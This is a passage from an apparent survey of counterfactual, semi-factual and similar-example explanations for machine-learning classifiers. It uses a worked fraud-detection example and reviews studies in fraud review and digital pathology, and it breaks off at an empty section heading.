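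iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced, gives the language model several attempts. After each one, it runs the classifier on the edited text. If the class has changed, it stops. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words with the highest feature attributions, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

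Wang and colleagues used iFlip to explain how BERT, an older and smaller language model, classified film reviews, news topics and the logical relation between two sentences. For the sentence pairs, they edited either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis). The table gives the share of LLaMA 3.3 70B's edits that changed BERT's classification. The figures in brackets show how similar in meaning the edited text was to the original, where 1 is identical. The iFlip row gives results for the version that uses written criticism.

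| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Logic, premise edited | Logic, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG, told which words matter | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| FIZLE, a plain request | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs, self-reflection | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |

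Averaged over all settings, iFlip changed the class 78.8% more often than the other methods, in relative terms, while similarity fell by 4.95%. Much of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. With a smaller language model, repeated attempts without feedback succeeded for 96% of film reviews and 74% of news articles, compared with at most 89% and 51% for the other methods. Telling the model which words mattered most raised the success rate by only about 1% over telling it which mattered least, though it reduced the amount of editing by 11%. It was also important to stop at the first success, because further rounds sometimes changed the class back.

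In a very small study, three people rated their satisfaction with edits of ten news articles. iFlip's edits averaged 5.1 out of 6, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE's and 2.7 for CGG's. The edits also have the same weakness as generated images. A language model that turns a business story into a sports story changes whatever it associates with sport, and the check with BERT confirms only that the edit as a whole was enough to change the classification.

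### Asking a language model about its own decision

Language models now do many classification tasks, so a user can ask the same model for both the decision and the counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues (2025) tested such counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed their answer but altered far more of the input than necessary. When asked for a minimal counterfactual, they usually altered too little to change their answer.

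In the fraud example, the amount has to fall from 1.6 to just under 0.8. A counterfactual with an amount of −1 would be valid but greatly exaggerate the change needed. One with an amount of 1.5 would look precise but be wrong, because the payment would still score 1.1. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports a similar problem with LLMs, whose predictions often disagreed with the counterfactuals they had just written.

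Both studies tested older models, so failure rates may be different for newer ones. A user can check validity by giving the edited case to the model in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer. Checking that the edit is minimal takes more work, because the user has to test whether smaller edits would also change the answer.

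## What does each kind of explanation reveal that the other does not?

To explain why the classifier flagged the query case, the bank can show an analyst the two most similar payments that the classifier also flagged, A and B. Or it can show the generated counterfactual, in which the amount falls from 1.6 to just under 0.8. One way to see what each explanation adds is to change either the classifier or the outcomes of past cases, and check which explanation changes too.

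### One payment, two explanations

The precedents for this flag are mixed, since A was fraud and B was legitimate. If A had also been legitimate, the analyst would have much less reason to believe the flag. But the counterfactual would be the same as long as the classifier's formula didn't change, so it gives no evidence about whether the flag was right.

Suppose the bank switches to a classifier that ignores the amount and flags any payment with a merchant novelty above 0.5. This classifier also flags the query case and payments A and B, so a search by raw distance returns the same two payments. The counterfactual is different, because the novelty now has to fall to 0.5 and changing the amount has no effect. A and B resemble the query case in both features, so they cannot show which one mattered. Jin and colleagues recommend setting similar examples side by side so that users can compare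 their features. This layout makes it easier to see which features match, but not which ones the classifier used.

Counterfactuals also have a gap, since they do not show how much the features they leave unchanged affect the decision. Suppose another classifier ignores novelty and flags every payment with an amount above 0.8. It agrees with the original classifier on the query case and all five past cases. Its closest counterfactual is also (0.8, 0.8), if distance is the sum of absolute changes. Yet novelty affects the original classifier's decision a good deal. If the merchant had been of average familiarity, the amount would have had to fall only to 1.33 rather than 0.8. To tell the two classifiers apart, the analyst has to change the novelty alone. The original classifier stops flagging the payment when novelty falls just below −0.4, while the other flags it at any novelty.

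Like a similar example, a native counterfactual has a known outcome. C was legitimate, so the classifier was right to let it through, but that doesn't show that the classifier was right to flag the query case.

### Why this rather than that?

A theory from philosophy accounts for much of this difference. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) starts by observing that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, and Q, often unspoken, is the foil. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he was a robber.

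Under the Difference Condition, proposed by the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Miller illustrates this with a classifier that labels a picture "crow". The absence of white plumage explains why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie". The bird's beak and feathers are also part of the reason for the label, but they don't explain that contrast because magpies have them too.

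The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", in which case contrastive questions would not be a distinct kind of question. Lipton replied that the second question requires a full account of both P and not-Q, which is more than people want. In Miller's example, someone who knows only that an insect has four wings can explain why a classifier called it a bee rather than a fly, which has two, but cannot give all the reasons for calling it a bee.

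An explanation can contrast a decision with something that didn't happen or with another real case. A generated counterfactual answers the first kind of question, such as "Why did the classifier flag this payment rather than let it through?" A native counterfactual answers the second kind, such as "Why did it flag this payment but not C?", by showing how the two payments differ. Some of those differences may not matter. In the NICE example, C's smaller amount would have been enough to change the decision without its more familiar merchant.

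People also ask why an output has changed, for example when the bank retrains its classifier and the new version flags payments that the old one let through. Answering this requires counterfactuals from both versions.

A similar example contains no such contrast, because the classifier gave both cases the same output. Only one of A and B was actually fraud. The classifier flagged both, so its formula cannot explain that difference, but an analyst who knows the two customers might be able to.

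The theory also explains why counterfactuals leave out so much. If someone drops a cigarette in a barn and the barn burns down, oxygen is one of the causes. But barns that don't burn down contain oxygen too, so nobody mentions it. In the counterfactual (0.8, 0.8), merchant novelty is like the oxygen, because it helped push the score above 0 but is the same in the original case and the counterfactual.

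When there are more than two classes, someone has to choose the foil. Jin and colleagues suggest letting users choose it, for instance by picking the class they had expected.

Once an explanation has identified a difference between two classes, similar examples can support it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of research on how people explain things, describes an imagined conversation between a person and a program that classifies pictures of spiders and insects. When the person asks why a picture is labelled "spider" instead of "beetle", the program points to the eight legs. The person then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider".

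### Semi-factuals

A semi-factual explanation describes a noticeable change to the case that would leave its class the same. An example is "Even if the amount had been 1.0 instead of 1.6, the classifier would still have flagged this payment." This is true because the score would have been 1.5 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.3.

The counterfactual shows that, at this level of novelty, the flag required an amount above 0.8, and the semi-factual shows that the amount didn't need to be as high as 1.6. Together they place the decision boundary between 0.8 and 1.0. Such a pair can mislead for more complicated classifiers. Poché and colleagues cite a warning from Cummins and Bridge that a line between the two cases may cross the boundary several times.

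Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual formally as the solution of

maximise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = f(x).

Taken literally, this would favour absurd answers. The fraud classifier would flag a payment 100 standard deviations above average, but an analyst would learn nothing from it. Poché and colleagues therefore add that the change should move towards the nearest part of the boundary.

Semi-factuals affect people's judgements differently from counterfactuals. In work described in *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), McCloy and Byrne (2002) used stories such as one about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Readers saw his choice as more of a cause when they learned that another dessert would have spared him, and as less of one when they learned that a banana split would have caused the same reaction. This effect could mislead a fraud analyst,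 because "Even if the amount had been 1.0" makes the amount sound unimportant, although it supplies 2.4 of the 3.2 points that the two features add to the score.

### From stronger precedents to generated cases

Semi-factuals grew out of work by Doyle and colleagues (2004) to find more convincing precedents, called *a fortiori* cases. If a doctor wants to send home a patient with a moderate temperature, a past patient who went home safely with a much higher temperature is a more convincing precedent than one with the same temperature. But people had to set by hand how convincing each difference was, and in one study the researchers had to revise these values halfway through.

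Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR (2006) chooses an example using the query's nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest case in a different class. Its simplest version picks the case in the query's class that is closest to that neighbour. Stricter versions also require the case to lie between the query and the neighbour, either overall or on most features. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham's 2009 method instead fits a simple model to the cases around the query and picks the one whose class is least certain under that model.

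KLEOR's simplest version and the 2009 method would both pick B for the query case if they use the classifier's predictions. B is the flagged payment closest to C, and it has the lowest fraud probability of the three. But B was legitimate, so it shows how far the classifier's flags extend but gives no reason to trust them.

Later methods mostly generate semi-factuals. PIECE (2021) finds features of an image that would be unusual in the other class and changes them one by one to values typical of that class. The last version before the predicted class changes is the semi-factual. S-GEN (2023) is intended to explain good outcomes. For example, it could show someone who got a loan at 5% interest that they could also have got one at 2%.

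### How the methods compared

In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested eight methods, four of them guided by counterfactuals, on seven tabular datasets. The table shows how the three methods with the best average ranks placed on each measure (1 is best). Most Distant Neighbours (MDN), Aryal and Keane's own baseline, looks for a real case in the query's class that matches the query on many features but has an extreme value on another. C2C-VAE uses a neural network to learn the differences between classes, then moves part of the way from the query towards the other class. Local-Region is the 2009 method.

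| Method | Uses a counterfactual | Distance from query | Plausibility | Low risk of confusion with the other class | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | no | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C2C-VAE | yes | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Local-Region | no | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Here robustness means that small changes to the query don't greatly change the semi-factual. No method met every goal well, partly because the goals conflict. For example, a semi-factual far from the query is more likely to resemble the other class. DSER, a method designed to explain why a classifier declined to make a prediction, usually changed only one feature, but its semi-factuals were the closest to the query on all seven datasets.

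Aryal and Keane concluded that counterfactual guidance doesn't determine which methods do best. The results support that but don't show that guidance has no effect, because the eight methods differ in many other ways. Methods that return real cases scored better on plausibility, but plausibility was measured by distance to the nearest training case, which favours those methods.

These methods don't explain why such a large change leaves the class the same. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) addresses this with a method called ISF, which also identifies a "hidden" feature that keeps the case in its class, as in "Even if you had asked for $65,000, you would have been approved, because you have a fair credit score."

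ISF takes each feature in turn and searches for plausible cases in the query's class that change this feature as much as possible and the others as little as possible. It then creates ten cases between the query and each case it finds, and uses SHAP to track every feature's contribution. It looks for a seesaw pattern, in which the changed feature's contribution falls while another feature's rises. ISF identifies the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the hidden feature.

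Aryal and Keane found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from earlier methods. Almost all of ISF's semi-factuals showed it on four of five datasets, as expected, because ISF selects for it. A more informative result is that ISF also beat the best results from the eight earlier methods on sparsity and on a version of the trust score on all five datasets. In a small study, 15 people mostly preferred explanations that named the hidden feature.

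The fraud example shows both the value of naming a hidden feature and a limit of the seesaw test. At an amount of 1.6, the classifier would flag the payment unless its novelty fell to −0.4, whereas at 1.0 novelty would only have to fall to 0.5 to avoid the flag. The unfamiliar merchant therefore keeps the smaller payment flagged, which an analyst would want to know. But novelty adds 0.8 to the score at both amounts, so SHAP would show no seesaw if it measured contributions to the score.

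### Matching explanations to questions

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) matches explanations to common user questions drawn from interviews with 20 designers. It recommends similar examples with the same output for "why?", counterfactuals for "how to be that?", and different cases with the same output for "how to still be this?". *Questioning the AI* (2020) adds that "how to be that?" often implies the smallest change needed, and "how to still be this?" the largest change allowed. Jin and colleagues object that no user studies showed that the recommended methods answer these questions.

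A prediction's reliability is harder to establish. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish cases where the classes overlap from cases where the model has too little data. They found that where classes overlap, the nearest training case whose label differs from the prediction tends to be closer to the query case. As with the trust score, B's closeness is therefore a reason for caution. Where data are lacking, they recommend giving no explanation.

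Similar examples can also reveal wrong labels. B's nearest neighbour among the past cases is A, which was a fraud, so the bank might check whether B was also a fraud that the cardholder never noticed.

To find out whether the classifier uses an irrelevant feature, such as the last digit of the card number, the analyst can change only that feature. If the class changes, the classifier uses the feature. If the class stays the same, the feature may still affect the score.

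| Question | Similar examples | Counterfactual | Semi-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this prediction reliable? | Partly, if the cases are close and their outcomes are known | Only shows how near the boundary is | Only shows that some changes leave the class the same |
| Is a label wrong? | Can point to suspicious labels, which someone must then check | No, if generated; a native one may have a suspicious label | No, if generated; a real case may have a suspicious label |
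| Is the model using an irrelevant feature? | A shared trait is only a clue | Yes, if changing that feature alone changes the class | Shows that a particular change to the feature wasn't decisive, not that the model ignores it |
| What would change the outcome? | No | Yes | Shows what would not be enough |
| How different could the case be and still get this output? | Only within the range of the cases shown | Shows one point where the output is different | Yes, for the change shown |

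## What have these explanations done for fraud review?

A fraud analyst has to decide whether the classifier is right about each alert. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at a large online retailer. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments that score below 500 (about 82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (about 3%). Analysts review the rest, using details such as the addresses, the device and the card's history. They can approve a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

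Analysts therefore see the payments that are hardest for the model to classify, and the most similar past cases probably have mixed outcomes. Each of these payments also has two kinds of counterfactual, a slightly safer payment that the system would have approved and a slightly riskier one that it would have declined.

### Rare fraud, late labels and changing schemes

Fraud is usually rare. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* uses a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, of which 492, or 0.17%, are fraudulent. Even a fraudulent payment may therefore have mostly legitimate neighbours. If a bank drops some legitimate payments to speed up the search for neighbours, fraud will look more common to analysts than it is. Suppose that 2% of the payments similar to an alert were fraud. If the bank keeps every fraud but only one in ten legitimate payments, 17% of the similar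 payments the analyst sees will be fraud.

Legitimate payments outnumber flagged ones, which makes it easier to find a counterfactual for an alert. Explaining why the classifier let a payment through is harder, because it requires a flagged payment for comparison.

The rarity of fraud can also push the alert threshold far below a probability of one half. In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) simulated 1.56 million instant bank payments, of which 0.19% were criminal. The threshold with the lowest expected cost was a score of 0.0004. Converting the classifier to another file format changed its scores by less than a ten-millionth on average but produced 12% more alerts. A similarly small change could invalidate a counterfactual that lies just past the boundary, so a bank should check each counterfactual on the version of the classifier that raised the alert.

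Fraud labels arrive late, and some never arrive. In Abolfadl's simulation, a payment was labelled criminal only if a set of rules flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received that label, and those the rules missed were recorded as legitimate. A neighbour labelled "legitimate" may therefore be a crime that nobody has noticed. A generated counterfactual doesn't use these labels directly, but wrong labels in the training data may have put the decision boundary in the wrong place.

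Fraud schemes also change, which makes old neighbours less relevant. Weerts and colleagues suggest colouring neighbours by age or letting analysts filter them by date. But a filter that keeps only recent payments leaves fewer frauds, and recent frauds are the most likely to lack a label. A completely new scheme has no known frauds among its neighbours, so the neighbours could be falsely reassuring. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes a tool that helps analysts find new schemes by drawing heatmaps where they can spot suspicious clusters. It leaves known types of fraud to classifiers.

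A counterfactual correctly describes the current classifier even when that classifier is out of date. The bank might tell an analyst that a smaller payment would have been approved, although fraudsters have since switched to smaller payments.

### Neighbours on a dashboard at Rabobank

Weerts and colleagues built a dashboard of similar past cases for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. They had reason to doubt that feature attributions were enough. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants in all. In one, 102 students judged whether a classifier was right to predict that certain people had high incomes. They were correct 61% of the time with SHAP values and 59% without, which was not a significant difference. When they later explained their answers, some cited the true class of a similar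 case.

For each alert, the dashboard shows the classifier's fraud probability, a bar chart of SHAP values and a plot of neighbours. It produces the plot in two steps:

1. It searches past cases with known outcomes for the *k* cases whose SHAP values are closest to those of the alert. The analyst sets *k* with a slider. The search doesn't filter by predicted class, so it can return payments like C that the classifier let through.
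2. It draws the alert and its neighbours as points, placed so that the distances between them match their dissimilarity as closely as possible. The colour of each point shows whether the payment was fraud.

Weerts and colleagues chose SHAP values because payments with similar features can get very different treatment. When they grouped the bank's transactions by SHAP values, they found clear clusters, and the classifier made more mistakes in some than in others. This suggests that an alert's neighbours can indicate how reliable the classifier is for that type of payment.

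To test the plot, Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst who becomes more confident in an alert for every fraudulent neighbour and less confident for every legitimate one. Closer neighbours count for more:

confidence = Σⱼ (yⱼ/dⱼ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼ),

where dⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and yⱼ is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment.

For the query case, A has a weight of 1/0.224 = 4.47 and B has a weight of 1/0.316 = 3.16. Only A was fraud, so the estimated fraud probability is 4.47/(4.47 + 3.16) = 0.59. Adding C, with a weight of 0.97, lowers it to 0.52. The classifier's own probability is 0.77.

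| Neighbours | Raw distances | SHAP distances | Ignoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

With so few neighbours, one label can change the result greatly. If B had been fraud, the estimate from A and B would be 1.

The experiment used random forests on the bank's fraud data and three public datasets about incomes, speech sounds and customers who leave a company. Weerts and colleagues ranked the alerts once by the simulated analyst's confidence and once by the classifier's. They compared the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct alerts are nearer the top. This measure depends only on the order of the alerts, so the gap between 0.59 and 0.77 doesn't show which estimate is better.

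On average across *k* from 1 to 500, the simulated analyst mostly ranked alerts better than the classifier on three of the four datasets, including the fraud data. On the income data it did worse, except within a narrow range of *k*. Using SHAP distances for both the search and the plot worked best on every dataset except the one about departing customers. Ignoring distance always gave the worst results, which supports showing analysts how close each neighbour is.

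On the fraud data, the simulated analyst typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the classifier. Showing only the nearest case, as Nugent and Cunningham did, may therefore give an analyst too little evidence.

The formula produced the gain without a human analyst. It weighs every neighbour consistently and uses no other information. A person might misread a plot of 20 points, or might do better than the formula by noticing something in the payment's details. A bank could use the formula's output as a second score without showing anyone the neighbours.

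Four Rabobank fraud analysts tried the dashboard in individual sessions, thinking aloud. On average, they rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 on a second scale, apparently for ease of use. Their comments suggested that the plot showed what they already sensed about which fraud rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expected it to help most with unfamiliar kinds of alert. They didn't measure whether the analysts made better or faster decisions.

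### Explaining the decision to raise an alert

The case for counterfactuals in fraud review rests on the difference between a score and a decision. A bank may raise an alert because of the fraud probability, the possible loss and evidence from other payments. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an explanation should identify the inputs that led to the decision, which feature attributions for the score may not do.

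Counterfactual explanations of fraud decisions extend Martens and Provost's method for documents. They replace features with ordinary values until the decision changes, whereas the original method deletes words until the class changes. For example, a system might flag a card payment made at a casino abroad. If the system would not have flagged the payment in the cardholder's home country, the location is an explanation. If it also would not have flagged a more typical kind of purchase abroad, the casino is another. An analyst could use these explanations to decide what to check, such as whether the cardholder is travelling.

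For the query case, the ordinary value of each feature is its average, 0. Replacing the amount with its average lowers the fraud probability from 0.77 to 0.23, while replacing the merchant novelty lowers it only to 0.60. Replacing both lowers it to 0.12. If the bank raises alerts above 0.5, the amount alone explains this alert. If it lowers the threshold to 0.2 to catch more fraud, replacing the amount is no longer enough to prevent the alert, so the explanation becomes the amount and the novelty together. The attributions are 2.4 for the amount and 0.8 for the novelty at either threshold.

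Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated decisions on real loan applications. One applicant would have got a loan if either the loan amount or the income had been average. When the researchers made the threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, both changes became necessary. SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5 both times, even though they had applied it to the decision instead of the score.

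This is a good reason to compute counterfactuals from the complete alert system, including its threshold. The comparison examined only what the explanations contain, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals help analysts catch fraud.

*A Comparative Analysis of SHAP, LIME, ANCHORS, and DICE* (Raufi, Finnegan and Longo, 2024) compared four explanation methods on a card fraud neural network trained on 25,128 cases. SHAP and LIME score features, Anchors finds a rule that is enough to produce the prediction, and DiCE generates several different counterfactuals. DiCE did worse than the other three on stability, separability and similarity, which roughly measure whether similar payments get similar explanations and different payments get different ones.

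Low stability is a practical problem if two almost identical alerts come with unrelated counterfactuals. But it doesn't make either counterfactual wrong, since a payment can have many valid ones and DiCE is designed to produce varied ones. The scores are also little help in judging which method would be most useful to an analyst.

### Systems from 2026

A more recent system, by Abolfadl, explains a score by removing earlier payments from the account's history, as in "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold". Abolfadl prefers these explanations to attributions because an investigator can check the payments against the account. The search is also fast enough for instant payments, taking less than 4 milliseconds in 99% of cases. The tests used simulated payments, so they show that such explanations are feasible but not that they help investigators.

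*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses counterfactuals to check explanations that a language model writes about possible money laundering, so the analyst may never need to see the counterfactuals themselves. The language model proposes a few small edits to the factors it cited, and rules exclude impossible edits, such as negative amounts. If an explanation cites a rapid series of transfers as suspicious, for instance, slowing them down should make the case look less suspicious.

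A language model can also review the alert itself. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested one on simulated mobile payments that were difficult for the classifier. The model could request the transaction's details, the classifier's score with its largest SHAP values, information about the accounts, and distances to past cases with known labels. It correctly classified 65.0% of a balanced sample, compared with 71.7% for a threshold on the classifier's score. In most cases where the two methods disagreed, the language model had replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason every time.

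This result is a reason not to judge evidence by how convincing the resulting argument sounds. It doesn't show that the past cases caused the problem, because the language model had other evidence too. Human analysts might also use the past cases differently.

Feedback from analysts has mostly concerned attributions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts found charts of SHAP values slow to interpret. They said written summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert needed a closer look.

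### Experiments with professional analysts

Two experiments at the same online retailer measured what analysts did as well as what they said. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline real past payments. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a similar method.

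Accuracy fell from 62.0% with the data alone to 51.0% with the score, then rose to between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. That rise was not statistically significant. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. To make it more realistic, they used the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let analysts escalate difficult cases. They also increased the sample to 500 payments per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an IP address.

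Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the retailer. They assumed that declining a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer may lose the sale and possibly the customer, and that approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value. Possible revenue is 4 times the value of all legitimate payments, which includes customers' future purchases.

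| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. They declined fewer legitimate payments but caught about the same share of the frauds, and a missed fraud costs more than a declined legitimate payment. Adding real explanations improved none of these measures, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per payment, but the analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with the score alone.

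With only three analysts, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The order of the conditions may also have affected the times. SHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, when analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

The table also shows why a study needs a condition in which analysts see the score without explanations. Analysts who saw explanations were faster than those who saw only the data, but the score accounts for that gain. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) reported in *Instance-level explanations for fraud detection* that two explanation dashboards dramatically sped up an insurance fraud team's work. A case study like this cannot easily separate the effect of the explanations from that of the rest of the system.

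These experiments tested attributions, so they don't show that similar cases or counterfactuals would fail too. Past cases show how comparable payments turned out, which attributions don't. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. But the experiments do weaken the evidence from Rabobank's usability test, because people can rate an explanation favourably without making better decisions. They also suggest that reading 20 neighbours could take more time than it saves.

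A comparable test of the Rabobank dashboard would give some analysts the score alone, some the score with real neighbours, and some the score with randomly chosen past cases. Another group could see a counterfactual. The test would have to use old payments, whose outcomes are known, but show only the neighbour labels the bank had at the time of each alert. Otherwise analysts would have information they could not have had in their daily work, and the neighbours would seem more useful than they are.

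## What have these explanations shown in pathology?

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and many laboratories now scan these slices so that classifiers can examine them too. Pathologists already compare new cases with known ones, so explanations that show similar cases fit easily into their work. Researchers have mostly used counterfactuals to test the classifiers, and have found faults that ordinary measures of accuracy missed.

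### From a glass slide to a prediction

Before scanning a slice of tissue, a laboratory usually stains it with two dyes, which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most other structures pink. The scan is called a whole-slide image. According to *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, a typical slice of about a square centimetre produces hundreds of millions or billions of pixels. That is too many for an ordinary image classifier, so a program cuts the image into thousands of small square tiles. A neural network called an encoder then converts each tile into a feature vector. Most recent encoders are foundation models, which have learned general features of tissue from huge collections of unlabelled tiles.

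Hospitals usually have a diagnosis for each slide or patient but no labels for the tiles. Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier on such data. For cancer detection, it assumes that a cancer slide contains at least one tumour tile and that a healthy slide contains none. In the most common design, the classifier gives each tile i an attention weight aᵢ and bases its prediction on the weighted average of the tile vectors xᵢ,

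h = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ,

where the weights add up to 1.

Averaging tile scores can make a classifier miss a small tumour. Suppose a slide has 10,000 tiles, a healthy tile scores −1, a tumour tile scores 6, and the classifier reports cancer if the attention-weighted average is above 0. Suppose also that each tumour tile gets 100 times as much attention as a healthy one. With 20 tumour tiles, the tumour gets 17% of the attention and the average is 0.17, so the classifier reports cancer. With 10, the tumour gets 9% of the attention and the average is −0.36, so the classifier misses it.

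A heatmap of the attention weights would still show those 10 tiles brighter than the rest of the slide, and a pathologist might assume the classifier had found the tumour. Attention weights are also never negative, so the heatmap doesn't show whether a bright tile raised or lowered the cancer score.

### Searching for similar tissue

Google's SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which Hegde and colleagues described in 2019, searches an archive of slides for tissue that resembles a region chosen by the pathologist. It compares feature vectors from a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. In tests, it found images with similar tissue features, from the same organ, and with a similar Gleason grade, a measure of how abnormal a prostate cancer's growth pattern is. Pathologists who did not know which results came from SMILY and which were random rated SMILY's higher.

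SMILY doesn't explain a classifier, because its results don't depend on one. A hospital could still show SMILY's results beside a classifier's diagnosis as a second source of evidence, provided the pathologist knows the two are independent.

Pathologists also mean different things by "similar". One may want tissue with the same arrangement of glands, while another may want the same kind of cell regardless of the glands. In a second 2019 study at Google, Cai and colleagues gave pathologists three ways to refine a search. They could select a smaller region, mark results as good examples of what they wanted, or ask for more or less of a concept such as fused glands. For the last option, the program moves the query's feature vector in a direction that represents the concept and then searches again.

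In two evaluations, pathologists preferred this version to an ordinary search interface. They found the images more useful for diagnosis and trusted the algorithm more, and their diagnostic accuracy was no lower. Some used the tools in a way Cai and colleagues hadn't planned, to find out how the search worked and whether a surprising result was the algorithm's mistake or their own.

These results are a good reason to let users adjust what counts as similar, but they don't show that similar cases improve diagnosis. The study compared two search interfaces, and accuracy didn't clearly rise with either. Without a clear gain in accuracy, greater trust is an improvement only if the pathologists trusted the search too little before.

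### How pathologists judge explanations

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) describe *The Explainability Paradox* as the first study to combine several research methods to examine how users interact with explanations in digital pathology. Their sample explanations included heatmaps, prototypes, counterfactuals and trust scores, which compare a case's distances to different classes. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding that pathologists preferred visual explanations because these matched how they think and fitted into their work.

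Manz and colleagues tested five kinds of heatmap with 15 pathologists at a hospital in Augsburg, Germany. A classifier had assigned Gleason grades to tiles from prostate biopsies, and the heatmaps marked the areas that influenced it. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of 10 slides. They rated Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, above methods that mark fine details or single pixels, and ranked it first in 66% of the evaluations. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, they agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 they agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy.

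The pathologists sometimes seemed to misread the heatmaps. They had trouble telling the classifier's grades apart from the explanation of those grades. Some also found the colours confusing because they associated red with malignant tissue, while one kind of heatmap used red for the areas that mattered most to the classifier.

A software mistake inverted one of the two overlays for Grad-CAM, an older version of the winning method, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least. Grad-CAM still came second, which shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. The result is weaker evidence of uncritical reading than it seems, because the other Grad-CAM overlay was correct and pathologists preferred it in 33 of the 44 evaluations.

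Manz and colleagues also chose slides that the classifier generally graded accurately, so they could learn whether pathologists liked the explanations, but not whether the explanations helped pathologists notice a wrong grade. They did not measure how accurately the pathologists graded the slides.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) suggests using each kind of explanation to detect a different problem. Counterfactuals identify unstable predictions, which a small change to the tissue would reverse. The nearest training cases, which the paper calls prototypes, identify ambiguous tissue if their labels differ. A low trust score is meant to identify tissue unlike anything in the training data.

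The usual trust score is a ratio, so a tile that is very far from every class can still get a high score if it is much further from one class than another. The distance to the nearest case is a better warning that the tissue is unfamiliar. Innani and colleagues point out that each hospital and scanner also needs its own similarity threshold.

### Removing and adding tissue

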